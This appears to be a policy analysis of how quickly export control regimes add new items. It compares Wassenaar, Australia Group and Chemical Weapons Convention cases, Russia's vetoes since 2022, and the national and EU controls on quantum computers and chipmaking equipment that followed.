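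Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, so it could not have vetoed the addition. Yet the group listed these precursors three months after the treaty conference acted, and Russia did take part in that conference. Russia's absence from the group therefore did not by itself produce an earlier decision, though the group may have been waiting for the treaty to define the agents.

The addition of Novichok agents was quick if measured from the Salisbury attack, but Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s. They kept the agents out of the original treaty negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of weapon. A former Soviet chemist published the structures about a decade before the attack. The agents stayed off the schedules for at least two decades after Western governments learned of them, mostly because no government asked to add them.

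### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The slowest case is the UN talks on weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 ratifying countries decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

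Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained afterwards that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably.

These talks are weak evidence that consensus is slow when everyone cooperates. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). Campaigners accused Russia in particular of obstruction. The aim is also more ambitious than an export control, because a rule on autonomous weapons could limit what a country's own armed forces may use, while a Wassenaar entry only requires its companies to apply for licences.

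The Geneva talks show how long a consensus forum can continue without a decision. Wassenaar has a three-year limit on failing proposals, but the governments in Geneva could keep extending their discussion, and most recently extended it by two more years.

### The durations compared

The table uses the normal March deadline where the date of a Wassenaar proposal is confidential, so those totals are minimums.

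| Case | First proposal | Agreement | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software, EU | By March 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 | At least 21 months |
| Intrusion software, US | By March 2013 | December 2013, revised December 2017 | 7 March 2022 | At least 9 years |
| Transistor design software, US | By March 2021 | December 2021 | 14 October 2022 | At least 19 months |
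| Novichoks, Chemical Weapons Convention | 25 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 (treaty) | 19 months |
| Novichok precursors, US | Confidential | February 2020 | 17 June 2020 | 27 months from the attack |
| Autonomous weapons, UN | Discussions from 2013 | Only to draft rules, November 2026 | None | 13 years so far |

A common estimate, which CSIS gives without an example, is that an addition takes up to three years. Both Wassenaar cases fit this estimate if we count only the time to the first agreement. Members probably took between nine and 21 months to agree on the transistor software, and less than three years to agree on the surveillance tools, even counting from the start of the Arab Spring. The United States took far longer than three years to start enforcing the control on intrusion software, but the EU did not. Three years is also a maximum, and people who quote it as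 the usual time make Wassenaar look slower than the evidence warrants.

In these cases, governments that wanted a control could agree on one by consensus within about a year, even with Russia taking part. But the quickest case still took around 19 months from proposal to enforcement, which is long compared with the pace of AI development. Excluding Russia would not by itself shorten the regime's yearly decision cycle or the time countries take to implement controls nationally.

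The intrusion software case is a particular problem for advocates of a smaller regime. Britain wrote the proposal, the EU enacted it, and American companies and researchers objected to it. The dispute was largely among countries that would belong to any like-minded group, and they would have faced the same problem of definition in a smaller regime. A smaller group might have corrected the text sooner, with fewer governments to persuade, but it could not have made the United States publish its rule in 2018 instead of 2021.

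### Why famous cases can mislead

The four well-known cases are not a random sample. Wassenaar members must have considered several hundred proposals between 2012 and 2021, at roughly 60 a year, and many were small changes to existing entries. Each of the four is well documented for a reason that also affected its speed. Intrusion software became famous because the control went wrong, the Novichok additions followed an attack that made headlines around the world, and the transistor software benefited from a special American procedure. Some of these biases make the process look faster and others make it look slower.

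In the transistor case, the bureau accelerated four items from the December 2021 decisions and left the others for a later rule. Judging the speed of American enforcement by those four alone would underestimate the delay for the rest.

Failed proposals are even harder to count. In July 2015 Germany imposed national controls on two more kinds of surveillance technology, monitoring centres and systems for storing communications data. It said it would promote these controls within Wassenaar, but neither technology was on the Wassenaar list by the end of 2017. Outsiders cannot tell whether Germany made a formal proposal, who opposed it or how long members discussed it. An average based on successful additions leaves out cases like this, so it probably makes consensus look faster than it is.

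A fairer test would cover every new entry from several plenaries and record when a range of members began to enforce each one. The secretariat could add the dates of the original proposals, including failed ones, without revealing which government objected.

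## What one determined objector has blocked since 2022

Russia has stayed in Wassenaar and kept its veto since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI call Russia's vetoes of new list items arguably the most significant problem the regimes face. Members have still added new controls since then, but they have largely failed to add them for quantum computers or for the chips and chipmaking tools used for AI.

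### Four plenaries since the invasion

The nuclear and missile regimes need consensus even for a public statement, and they could not agree on one in 2022 or 2023. Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter on 2022, that Russia cannot block Wassenaar's annual summary of results because the plenary chair issues it alone. But these summaries include only what members agreed on, never what failed.

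The table combines the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) with its 2025 statement.

| Plenary | New controls named | Examples of changes to existing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November to 1 December 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, lasers, equipment for jamming satellite navigation |
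| 30 November 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, encryption |
| 4–5 December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal alloy powders used in industrial 3D printing | Directed energy weapons, semiconductor substrates |
| 3–4 December 2025 | None | Lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes |

Russia has therefore not blocked every change to the lists. In 2022 it also let members confirm earlier controls on sub-orbital craft and two kinds of surveillance technology. Notes in the entries for these controls had limited their validity.

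Some of the new controls were only partly new. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual use export controls updated* shows that the United States already controlled technology for parts of supersonic engines and, after the 2022 decision, moved it from one control list entry to another.

The 2025 statement is the first of the four to name no new control. Russia may have hardened its position, and the reported American limits on travel to Wassenaar meetings that year may have left members with fewer well-prepared proposals. The statement could also have left out a small addition, since the chairs give examples instead of full lists.

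Members were due to meet again in December 2026 under a South Korean chair and to mark the regime's thirtieth anniversary. The chair does not appear to have announced any results by 8 December.

Brockmann reports that members submitted 105 proposals in 2022, well above the 60 or so that Evans considered normal, perhaps because the pandemic had left a backlog. Members have not said how many they accepted, and nobody has published an acceptance rate. The US rule implementing that year's decisions changed 14 entries on the US list, but dividing 14 by 105 would be misleading because several proposals can affect one entry and some may have concerned arms that the United States controls on a separate list.

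### The proposals that failed

The public evidence of failure varies in quality from one technology to the next.

| Technology | Evidence that members failed to agree | Related changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | A senior US official said that Russia had blocked American proposals | None named |
| Chipmaking equipment | A Dutch minister predicted in 2023 that Russia might block a proposal | Equipment for certain electronic components (2023), semiconductor substrates (2024) |
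| Advanced computing chips | The EU listed some in 2025 and more in 2026, although no chair had announced a Wassenaar control on them | High-performance computers (2022) and electronics (2023) |
| Additive manufacturing | SIPRI names it among the technologies that governments discussed at Wassenaar and then controlled themselves | Technology for making metal alloy powders (2024) |

The quantum case is the clearest. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, the yearbook chapter on 2023, trace the report of a Russian block to Alan Estevez, who then ran American export controls. For chipmaking equipment, they cite only a forecast from the Dutch trade minister, who in March 2023 announced national controls and a plan to propose similar ones at Wassenaar, but thought consensus was unlikely. The evidence on computing chips is circumstantial. Additive manufacturing was at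 most a partial failure, since members agreed to control the technology for making the powders.

It is also unclear when Russia became the main obstacle. Wolf and Weinstein cite the failure of significant allied proposals in December 2022 as apparent evidence that Russia's membership does harm. But Brockmann, drawing on a Wassenaar secretariat presentation from that October, wrote that proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing would probably need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". When a technology is young, experts find it hard to write a control-list entry that will not soon be out of date. On that account, some of the 2022 proposals would have failed even if Russia had been friendly.

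By 2024 there was stronger evidence that Russia was blocking new controls. That May the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, referred to controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*. If Dombrovskis was right, the experts had finished their work on these controls and only Russia's consent was missing. SIPRI also attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

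### Whose account this is

Almost all of this evidence comes from governments that oppose Russia or from researchers who rely partly on those governments. Wassenaar officials do not discuss the vetoes in public. Molnár, the head of the secretariat, did not mention the vetoes in an August 2026 speech on the regime's thirty years.

Russia does not appear to have explained its objections either. The closest official comment is about the reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also work by consensus. In PIR Center's *From the NPT to Outer Space* (2025), deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov tells students that Russia is "ready to work towards achieving a result", but not unconditionally.

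Russia may be blocking new controls partly to avoid further sanctions. After the invasion, the United States, the EU and their partners based their lists of dual-use goods restricted for Russia partly on the regimes' control lists, as Brockmann notes, so a new Wassenaar entry could soon become a new sanction on Russia. Russian diplomats could argue that this breaks the founding promise not to direct the Arrangement against any state. If sanctions are the main concern, Russia should object most to controls on things it needs to import, such as chipmaking tools, and least to controls on things it builds itself, such as submarines. The results fit that pattern, but four plenaries with secret negotiations are too few to establish it.

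Other governments may also be letting Russia block proposals they dislike, since staying silent avoids a quarrel with Washington. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the other 41 members all wanted the controls that Russia blocked. Several later adopted such controls nationally. This is good evidence that those members had accepted the text, but it doesn't show what the others wanted.

### New members and chairs

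Russia can also keep countries out of Wassenaar. Montenegro, a NATO member and EU candidate, began trying to join about ten years ago and says it has met all the formal conditions. In a document on its EU accession, its government accuses Russia of obstructing the admission of new members "for some time", according to a Radio Free Europe report carried in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not answer the broadcaster's questions. The European Commission reports that an unnamed Wassenaar member has also blocked Albania from joining.

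Montenegro's laws already follow the Wassenaar lists, so excluding it leaves little uncontrolled. The veto would matter more if members wanted to admit a country with a large role in the AI supply chain, such as Singapore or Israel.

Russia is probably not the only reason Wassenaar's membership has stopped growing. Wassenaar last admitted a country, India, in 2017, more than four years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, has not grown since it admitted India in 2018. It had 43 participants, including the EU, at the end of 2023 and still had 43 when it met in June 2026, according to its chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026).

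In the nuclear and missile regimes, Russia has used its veto to limit who chairs the meetings. Brockmann and Héau found that it would accept only a few countries as chair, and Brazil ended up chairing both regimes for much of the same period. Russia has been more accommodating at Wassenaar, where Italy, Japan and South Korea have held the plenary chair since 2024. The Netherlands has chaired the Experts Group since 2025, even though it wanted controls on chipmaking equipment that it expected Russia to block.

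The other members cannot outvote Russia, because switching to majority voting would itself require consensus, as would expelling a member. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Wassenaar has no two-thirds vote to fall back on, so the other members can only persuade Russia, wait, or act outside the regime.

### The odds of unanimity

Even if Russia left, 41 governments would still have to agree. As a simple model of how hard that is, suppose each member accepts a given proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept it is then *pⁿ*.

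| Chance that each member accepts | All 42 accept | All 41 accept | All 10 in a small group accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12% | 12% | 60% |
| 98% | 43% | 44% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 81% | 81% | 95% |

When *p* is 98%, each government objects to one proposal in fifty, yet more than half of all proposals fail. Removing one typical member raises the chance that a proposal passes from 43% to 44%, while cutting the group to ten members almost doubles it.

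Russia is not a typical member on quantum computers. If it is certain to object, the proposal has no chance of passing while Russia remains a member and a 44% chance once it leaves. Russia's departure would therefore greatly improve the chances of proposals it is determined to block, but would barely affect others.

Under Wassenaar's unwritten rule, a proposal has three years to win agreement. If members decided afresh each year with the same odds, a proposal with a 43% chance of passing in any one year would have an 81% chance of passing by the third attempt, though this could take up to two extra years. The second and third attempts don't help if one government objects every time.

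The 98% figure is only an illustration, and governments do not decide independently. EU members coordinate their positions, and allies share intelligence about the same threats. If the 26 EU countries in Wassenaar always acted together, there would be 17 separate decisions instead of 42, and the chance of unanimity would rise from 43% to 71%. If all 42 members always agreed, the chance would be 98%. The simple model therefore makes consensus look harder than it is among friendly governments.

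It also treats the proposal as fixed, although the Experts Group's job is to revise proposals. A member that rejects a low power limit for lasers may accept a higher one, or may drop its objection in return for something else, as Russia did over the Novichoks. Such bargaining makes agreement more likely, but it takes time and can weaken the control. It also gives governments a reason to object to proposals they could accept, since an objection may win them a concession. If Russia is objecting mainly because of the sanctions, the technical experts in Vienna have no concession to offer it.

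### Why governments accept a veto

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the appeal of consensus in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that the harm a member suffers from being overruled falls as the required majority grows, and disappears under unanimity. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the required majority, and rise steeply near unanimity because the last few holdouts know that the rest cannot proceed without them.

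The best decision rule requires agreement from the number of members, *k*, that minimizes *E(k) + D(k)*, where *E(k)* is the expected harm from being overruled and *D(k)* is the effort of deciding. Unanimity is best only if being overruled would be very harmful or agreement is easy.

Wassenaar's founders had reason to fear being overruled, because the lists would restrict their own companies' exports. Russia had a further reason, since its new partners included most of the governments that had run CoCom against the Soviet Union. But the harm from delay depends on how fast the technology changes. A year's delay matters little for a control on parachutes, while a control on AI chips may be obsolete by the time members agree on it. The best *k* is therefore lower for fast-moving technologies than for the rest of the list.

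The founding document also lets each government decide for itself which sales to license. This seems to favour majority voting, because a government would lose less by being outvoted at Wassenaar than in a parliament, but it also means that an outvoted government could keep selling the item. Buyers would then turn to its companies, and the majority would have listed the item quickly without doing much to restrict it.

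### The next most reluctant member

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, offers a different way to judge what Russia's departure would change. It defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding veto players can rule out more changes, but only if their preferences differ enough from those of the existing ones. A new member whose views lie between those of the current members blocks nothing that they would not have blocked already.

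In a simplified example, governments are deciding how strictly to control a technology that nobody yet controls, on a scale from 0 (no control) to 10 (a near-total ban). Each government accepts any proposal that is closer to its preferred level than 0 is. Most members want a 6. One member with a large export industry wants a 2, so it accepts anything below 4. Russia wants 0 and rejects any control. If Russia leaves, the remaining members can agree on a control, but the exporter's veto keeps it below 4, short of the 6 that most members want.

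The Netherlands is in roughly this position on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it was ready to propose its national controls to all Wassenaar members, but it has since lobbied hard against the stricter controls in the American MATCH Act. Without Russia, members could perhaps have adopted the Dutch controls.

Tsebelis's theory also explains why small edits keep passing. When a limit is so outdated that companies everywhere need licences for ordinary products, every government gains from changing it, including Russia. The theory fits the change after 2021 better than a count of members does. Wassenaar had 42 members both when it agreed to control the transistor software and when it failed to agree on quantum computers, but Russia's interests were further from everyone else's the second time.

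Other members have blocked list changes too, as in the political protests that Evans recorded and the resistance in 2016 to narrowing the entry on intrusion software, but neither record identifies the governments responsible. The well-known cases with a named objector mostly concern membership:

- Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the missile regime in 2015, during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India joined the following year.
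- China has long opposed India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on the grounds that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Türkiye, which does not recognise the government of Cyprus, has blocked its accession to Wassenaar, according to complaints in the European Commission's reports on Türkiye's own bid to join the EU.

Italy's objection is the most relevant to plans for a smaller regime, because it came from a close American ally and had nothing to do with missiles.

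The Australia Group, which Russia does not belong to, is the closest thing to a test of how a regime works without it. The group kept working normally after the invasion and strongly condemned Russia's actions. In 2022 it added four marine toxins to its lists and removed cholera toxin, and in 2023 it added one chemical weapons precursor, dipropylamine. In 2023 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with Russia participating, added controls on three new processes for producing or upgrading heavy water, which some reactors use. The comparison is rough, because chemical and nuclear technology change more slowly than computing and nobody knows what else members proposed. Still, Russia's absence did not lead to many new categories. The Australia Group invited a guest speaker to its 2022 plenary to discuss the dangers of using AI to discover drugs, but none of the list changes that SIPRI describes for that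 year or the next concerned AI.

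## Whether states keep in step outside the regime

Members that could not add quantum computers or chipmaking tools to the Wassenaar list could still impose national controls on them, and from early 2024 many did. Those controls are the best evidence so far of how quickly friendly governments act without Russia, and of whether they stay aligned without a common text agreed in a regime.

### The national lists of 2024

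France acted 14 months after the plenary of December 2022, and others followed over the next eight months. The dates come from CSIS.

| Date in 2024 | Government | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | Britain | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
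| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around transistors, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The same few technologies recur in these governments' lists, so the governments were probably drawing on the same discussions. But the lists did not match. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists within the EU could differ in language, legal form and coverage. Norway's government acknowledged that its controls would work only if as many countries as possible introduced the same ones.

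The differences mattered most inside the EU. Companies can usually move goods between member states without a licence, so a company could send a machine that France controlled to a neighbour that didn't control it, then export it from there. Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner at the time, warned of this loophole in 2024. Hogan Lovells names seven member states that adopted national lists of emerging technologies before the EU acted: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden.

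EU law has a partial remedy, which lets member states apply each other's controls without drafting their own but does not require them to. Under Article 9 of the dual-use regulation, a member state can control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, but it must notify the others. The European Commission then publishes the national lists together. Under Article 10, any other member state can require licences for items on those lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

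The European Commission also wanted governments to coordinate new national lists before adopting them. It proposed a non-binding recommendation on this in January 2024. Late that year it told national officials that it expected to adopt the text in February 2025, 13 months after proposing it.

### The American licence exception

On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export a group of newly listed items to most of the world. The same rule exempted exports to countries that had equivalent controls, under License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls").

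Suppose an American company makes cooling systems for quantum computers. If Japan controls those systems and the bureau accepts the Japanese control as equivalent, the company can ship to Japan without applying for a licence. It has to apply and wait before selling the same system to a country without a matching control. A table on the bureau's website shows which countries qualify for which items.

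At the start, eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls: nine in Europe, Japan and Australia. CSIS counts 24 technologies under the exception, but not every country qualified for every technology. Canada was not among the eleven, but American exporters rarely need a licence to ship there.

The group can grow by one country and one item at a time. Nobody votes, so a government that dislikes a control can stay out but cannot block it. Staying out means losing easy access to American supplies of that item, which gives the government a reason to join. The incentive grows with the amount of American quantum hardware a country buys, and it is weak for a country that buys none.

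However, the US government alone decides what counts as equivalent, and a partner qualifies by having a control, regardless of how it handles licence applications. The exception therefore aligns control lists much more reliably than licensing decisions. Two countries could have identical entries for a chipmaking machine while one refuses nearly every sale to China and the other approves most of them.

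### How the EU adopted the blocked items

The Commission can amend the EU's common list without new legislation, but Article 17 of the dual-use regulation requires it to act "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or by ratifying treaties. Normally a regime adopts a change and the Commission copies it into the list.

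In its January 2024 white paper, the European Commission called for faster and more coordinated action on export controls. But *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS survey by Allen and Goldston (2025), quotes the Commission's admission that the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" to adopt uniform controls itself. That spring, in conclusions on the Commission's proposals, the Council, which represents the national governments, asked for further analysis of whether Article 17 could be used for "temporarily introducing new items" that member states had accepted in the regimes.

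All 27 governments then made the missing commitment themselves. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) relies on this declaration.

The new EU list took effect on 15 November 2025, nearly three years after the 2022 plenary. It applies directly in every member state, according to the European Commission's *List of dual-use items* (2025), so national parliaments did not have to enact it. Items without regime approval are numbered in a separate "500 series", which covers quantum computers (4A506), cryogenic cooling systems, lithography and etching equipment, some advanced computing chips and industrial 3D printers. Although the Council used the word "temporarily",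 the regulation's two articles set no expiry date.

The EU turned the governments' declaration into law in less than six months. If the governments had made it the day after the 2022 plenary, the controls could have been in force by the end of May 2023, before any of the national lists in the table. The Commission and the member states spent most of the three years deciding whether to act and on what legal basis.

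### Whether the legal basis is sound

An exporter that lost a sale could argue that the Commission exceeded its powers. Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of a regime. The exporter could say that if Russia blocked a proposal, Wassenaar made no decision and its members accepted no commitment under it. It could add that if the 27 EU governments then promised one another to control the item, they made an EU agreement, whatever they called it. The Commission's doubts in 2024 would help this argument.

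The Commission can reply that the article refers to what member states have accepted and does not expressly require the regime to have adopted it. Since Wassenaar members are free to control more than its lists contain, some of them can jointly promise to do so. This reading seems defensible, though generous.

Cyprus further complicates the Commission's reliance on a declaration by all 27 EU states. Türkiye has kept Cyprus out of Wassenaar, so Cyprus cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" in the declaration may account for this, meaning that all 27 accepted the commitments and 26 of them did so as Wassenaar members too.

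Past practice supports the Commission. The Brussels research centre CSDS (2025) reports that when the EU adopted an earlier version of the regulation, Cyprus and seven other member states were outside the missile regime, and Cyprus was also outside Wassenaar. One purpose of that regulation was to apply the regimes' requirements to those states. If the EU could act only on commitments that every member state had accepted inside a regime, much of its existing list would be open to challenge. The lack of a Wassenaar decision is therefore a more serious objection than Cyprus's absence from Wassenaar.

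The Council and the European Parliament let the regulation pass, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. By then, no single government could have stopped it, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object to such a measure.

### Consensus among 27

However, any one member state could have stopped the declaration of 23 May, because the Commission's legal argument depended on all of them having accepted the items. The EU had therefore replaced a consensus of 42 governments with a consensus of 27. This helped mainly because Russia was not among the 27, but the smaller number also helped. In the previous section's simple model, where each government independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 98%, the chance of unanimity rises from 43% to 58%.

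The EU did this again in 2026. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a register of EU papers, shows a first draft in late January and a revised one in mid-April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September. It took effect on 20 November, ten months after the first draft, according to *Check your material master* by the software company AEB.

This time the EU added equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in advanced chips. It also expanded the entry for integrated circuits and listed certain software libraries for information security. AEB and The Brussels Times describe controls on machines, components, materials, software and engineering know-how, but neither mentions trained AI models.

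The procedure has become regular. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates of the control list between 2021 and 2025, each of which took between nine and 13 weeks from adoption to publication. The Commission adopted a seventh measure, which removed Russia from the destinations eligible for simplified EU export permits, on 3 May 2022 and published it the next day. EU institutions can therefore act almost at once in an emergency, but removing a destination is easier than defining a technology.

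The Commission's power to amend the list is also temporary. It ran for five years from 9 September 2021 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's report was due nine months before the end of the period but came out less than seven weeks before, on 24 July 2026.

Governments also still use national lists when they do not want to wait for the yearly EU update. In January 2026, for example, the Council's working party received a translation of a control that the Belgian region of Flanders intended to adopt on its own.

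### The understanding on lithography

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had already formed a smaller group. In early 2023 they reached an understanding on restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. They did not publish it, so the dates of their controls have to guide any judgment of how closely they coordinated.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
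| March 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan announce plans for controls |
| July 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for advanced equipment |
| 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands adds less advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines |
| 1 April 2025 | The Netherlands adds measuring and testing equipment |

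Japan was more than nine months behind the United States, and the Netherlands almost eleven. Chinese companies used the time to stock up on chipmaking equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, in which imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

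Some of that increase may reflect the general growth of Chinese chipmaking. But both governments announced their controls months before enforcing them, which gave buyers a deadline. A machine that reaches a Chinese factory before the deadline can produce chips for years. A six-month delay in controlling such machines can therefore do lasting damage, even if enforcement is perfect from then on.

The Netherlands extended its controls to the older deep ultraviolet machines in September 2024, about 20 months after the understanding. Not all of this delay should count as defection, since the original understanding may not have covered those machines. The United States had also been restricting sales of two of the models to some Chinese factories under its own rules, so the Dutch measure partly moved licensing decisions from the US government to the Dutch government.

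The partners also did not copy the American licensing policy once their controls were in force. American officials normally refuse licences for controlled chips going to China. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume refusal for its equipment. The Dutch government described its policy as country-neutral and promised to judge each application on its merits. Companies in the three countries needed licences for similar machines but had different chances of getting them.

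### Legal power and political will

Allies may fall behind the United States on export controls because of their laws or their politics. Allen and Goldston surveyed the laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in March 2025, and found that which of the two is responsible depends on the kind of control.

| Type of control | What the United States does | What the allies could do in March 2025 |
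|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Adds its own entries, some for China alone | Add their own entries, but generally not for China alone |
| Named buyers | Puts Chinese companies on its Entity List | The EU and its members had to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had narrower lists |
| End use | Restricts items for making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction |
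| Services | Restricts Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China | Limited to weapons of mass destruction under export control law |
| Foreign-made items | Applies its rules abroad through the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

All of these governments could add chips and chipmaking machines to a national list. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU regulation, in force since 2021, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law. Both had these powers in October 2022, so a lack of legal authority does not explain their delay. Allen and Goldston leave open whether clumsy American diplomacy or Dutch and Japanese reluctance was more to blame.

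This finding qualifies Wolf and Weinstein's claim that most allies had little power to act outside the regimes before 2022. By the time of the chip controls, the main producers could list new items, but they lacked the means to aim a control at a particular buyer or at a whole industry in one country.

That gap weakened the 2023 understanding. In February 2023, Kevin Wolf told the US Senate that the Dutch and Japanese measures would not cover Dutch and Japanese citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, single out companies as the Entity List does, or address China's own production of chipmaking tools. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep supplying goods and services that their American competitors could not.

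An earlier dispute shows how companies can get around a control that covers only listed exports. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to ship certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank study that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

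Closing these gaps would take new legislation. EU sanctions can target individual companies, but they require unanimity among the member states. Governments may also prefer not to have the powers, since a minister who lacks the authority to blacklist a Chinese company can more easily refuse a US request to do so. Political will therefore affects which powers governments have as well as how they use them.

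The EU can make its members require a licence for an item, but each government decides on the applications and could approve them all. The European Commission (2026) reported that China was the largest destination for authorised dual-use exports in 2024, with 25% of a total slightly above €71 billion. Member states refused 487 transactions that year. These figures show that listed items can still be exported. They do not show that licensing was lax, because most dual-use exports have ordinary civilian customers.

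The Dutch government has been willing to extend its controls when it made the decision itself, as it did in September 2024, October 2024 and January 2025. Its dispute with Washington over the MATCH bill is about who makes that decision. The EU backs the Dutch on the principle that controls should be "agreed not imposed", in the words of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026).

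### Departures by the United States

The United States has itself departed from agreed controls, and from the policies it urged on its allies.

Drones are the clearest example. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agreed to a strong presumption against exporting missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They wrote the rule mainly for missiles, but it also covered large surveillance and attack drones that American manufacturers wanted to sell. The United States proposed relaxing the rule for slower drones but failed to win consensus.

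In July 2020 the first Trump administration nevertheless announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025, with the regime's text still unchanged, the second Trump administration went further and began to review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

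American officials could point out that the regime leaves licensing to each government and that a presumption is not a ban. But the consensus requirement had protected only the rule's wording. The United States relaxed the rule by reinterpreting it after other members had refused to relax it, and any of them could now do the same. A large producer can depart from a control this way within days, while the members may need years to agree on an amendment.

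The second departure was from the regimes' work. If the reports SIPRI cites are correct, the Commerce Department's March 2025 restrictions on travel to Wassenaar meetings and on staff contacts with foreign governments also affected the informal coalitions, because an exemption for countries with equivalent controls depends on officials comparing their lists and settling differences in wording. The EU's work on its 500 series did not depend on Washington in the same way and continued.

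The third was the change of policy on Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with about the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules so that officials would consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips up to a set level of performance, including the H200. The new rule also required independent testing in the United States and limited each chip's shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

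No regime had agreed to restrict the H200, so the United States broke no multilateral commitment by licensing it. But the decision undercut the reason the United States had given its partners for restricting chipmaking tools. A Dutch minister who stops ASML from selling a machine because China could use it to make advanced AI chips has to explain why an American company may sell China the chips. SIPRI notes that the Trump administration has also used its export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. It is hard for partners to align with controls that the United States may lift in a trade deal.

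The United States made the H200 decision alone, and its partners had no procedure for contesting it, whether or not it was the right choice. Supporters of the decision could argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers while the best chips remain restricted.

### What the coalitions gained and gave up

The coalitions clearly acted sooner than Wassenaar, which had still not announced controls on quantum computers by December 2026. The first national lists came 14 months after the failed plenary, and the EU's came after 35 months. But the 14 months included no negotiation with Russia, and the governments had already discussed the technologies in Vienna. For comparison, the control on transistor software took about 19 months from proposal to American enforcement, if a member submitted the proposal in March 2021. Counting from the failed plenary, France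 was quicker than that but the EU took far longer, so leaving Russia out made these controls possible without reliably making them faster.

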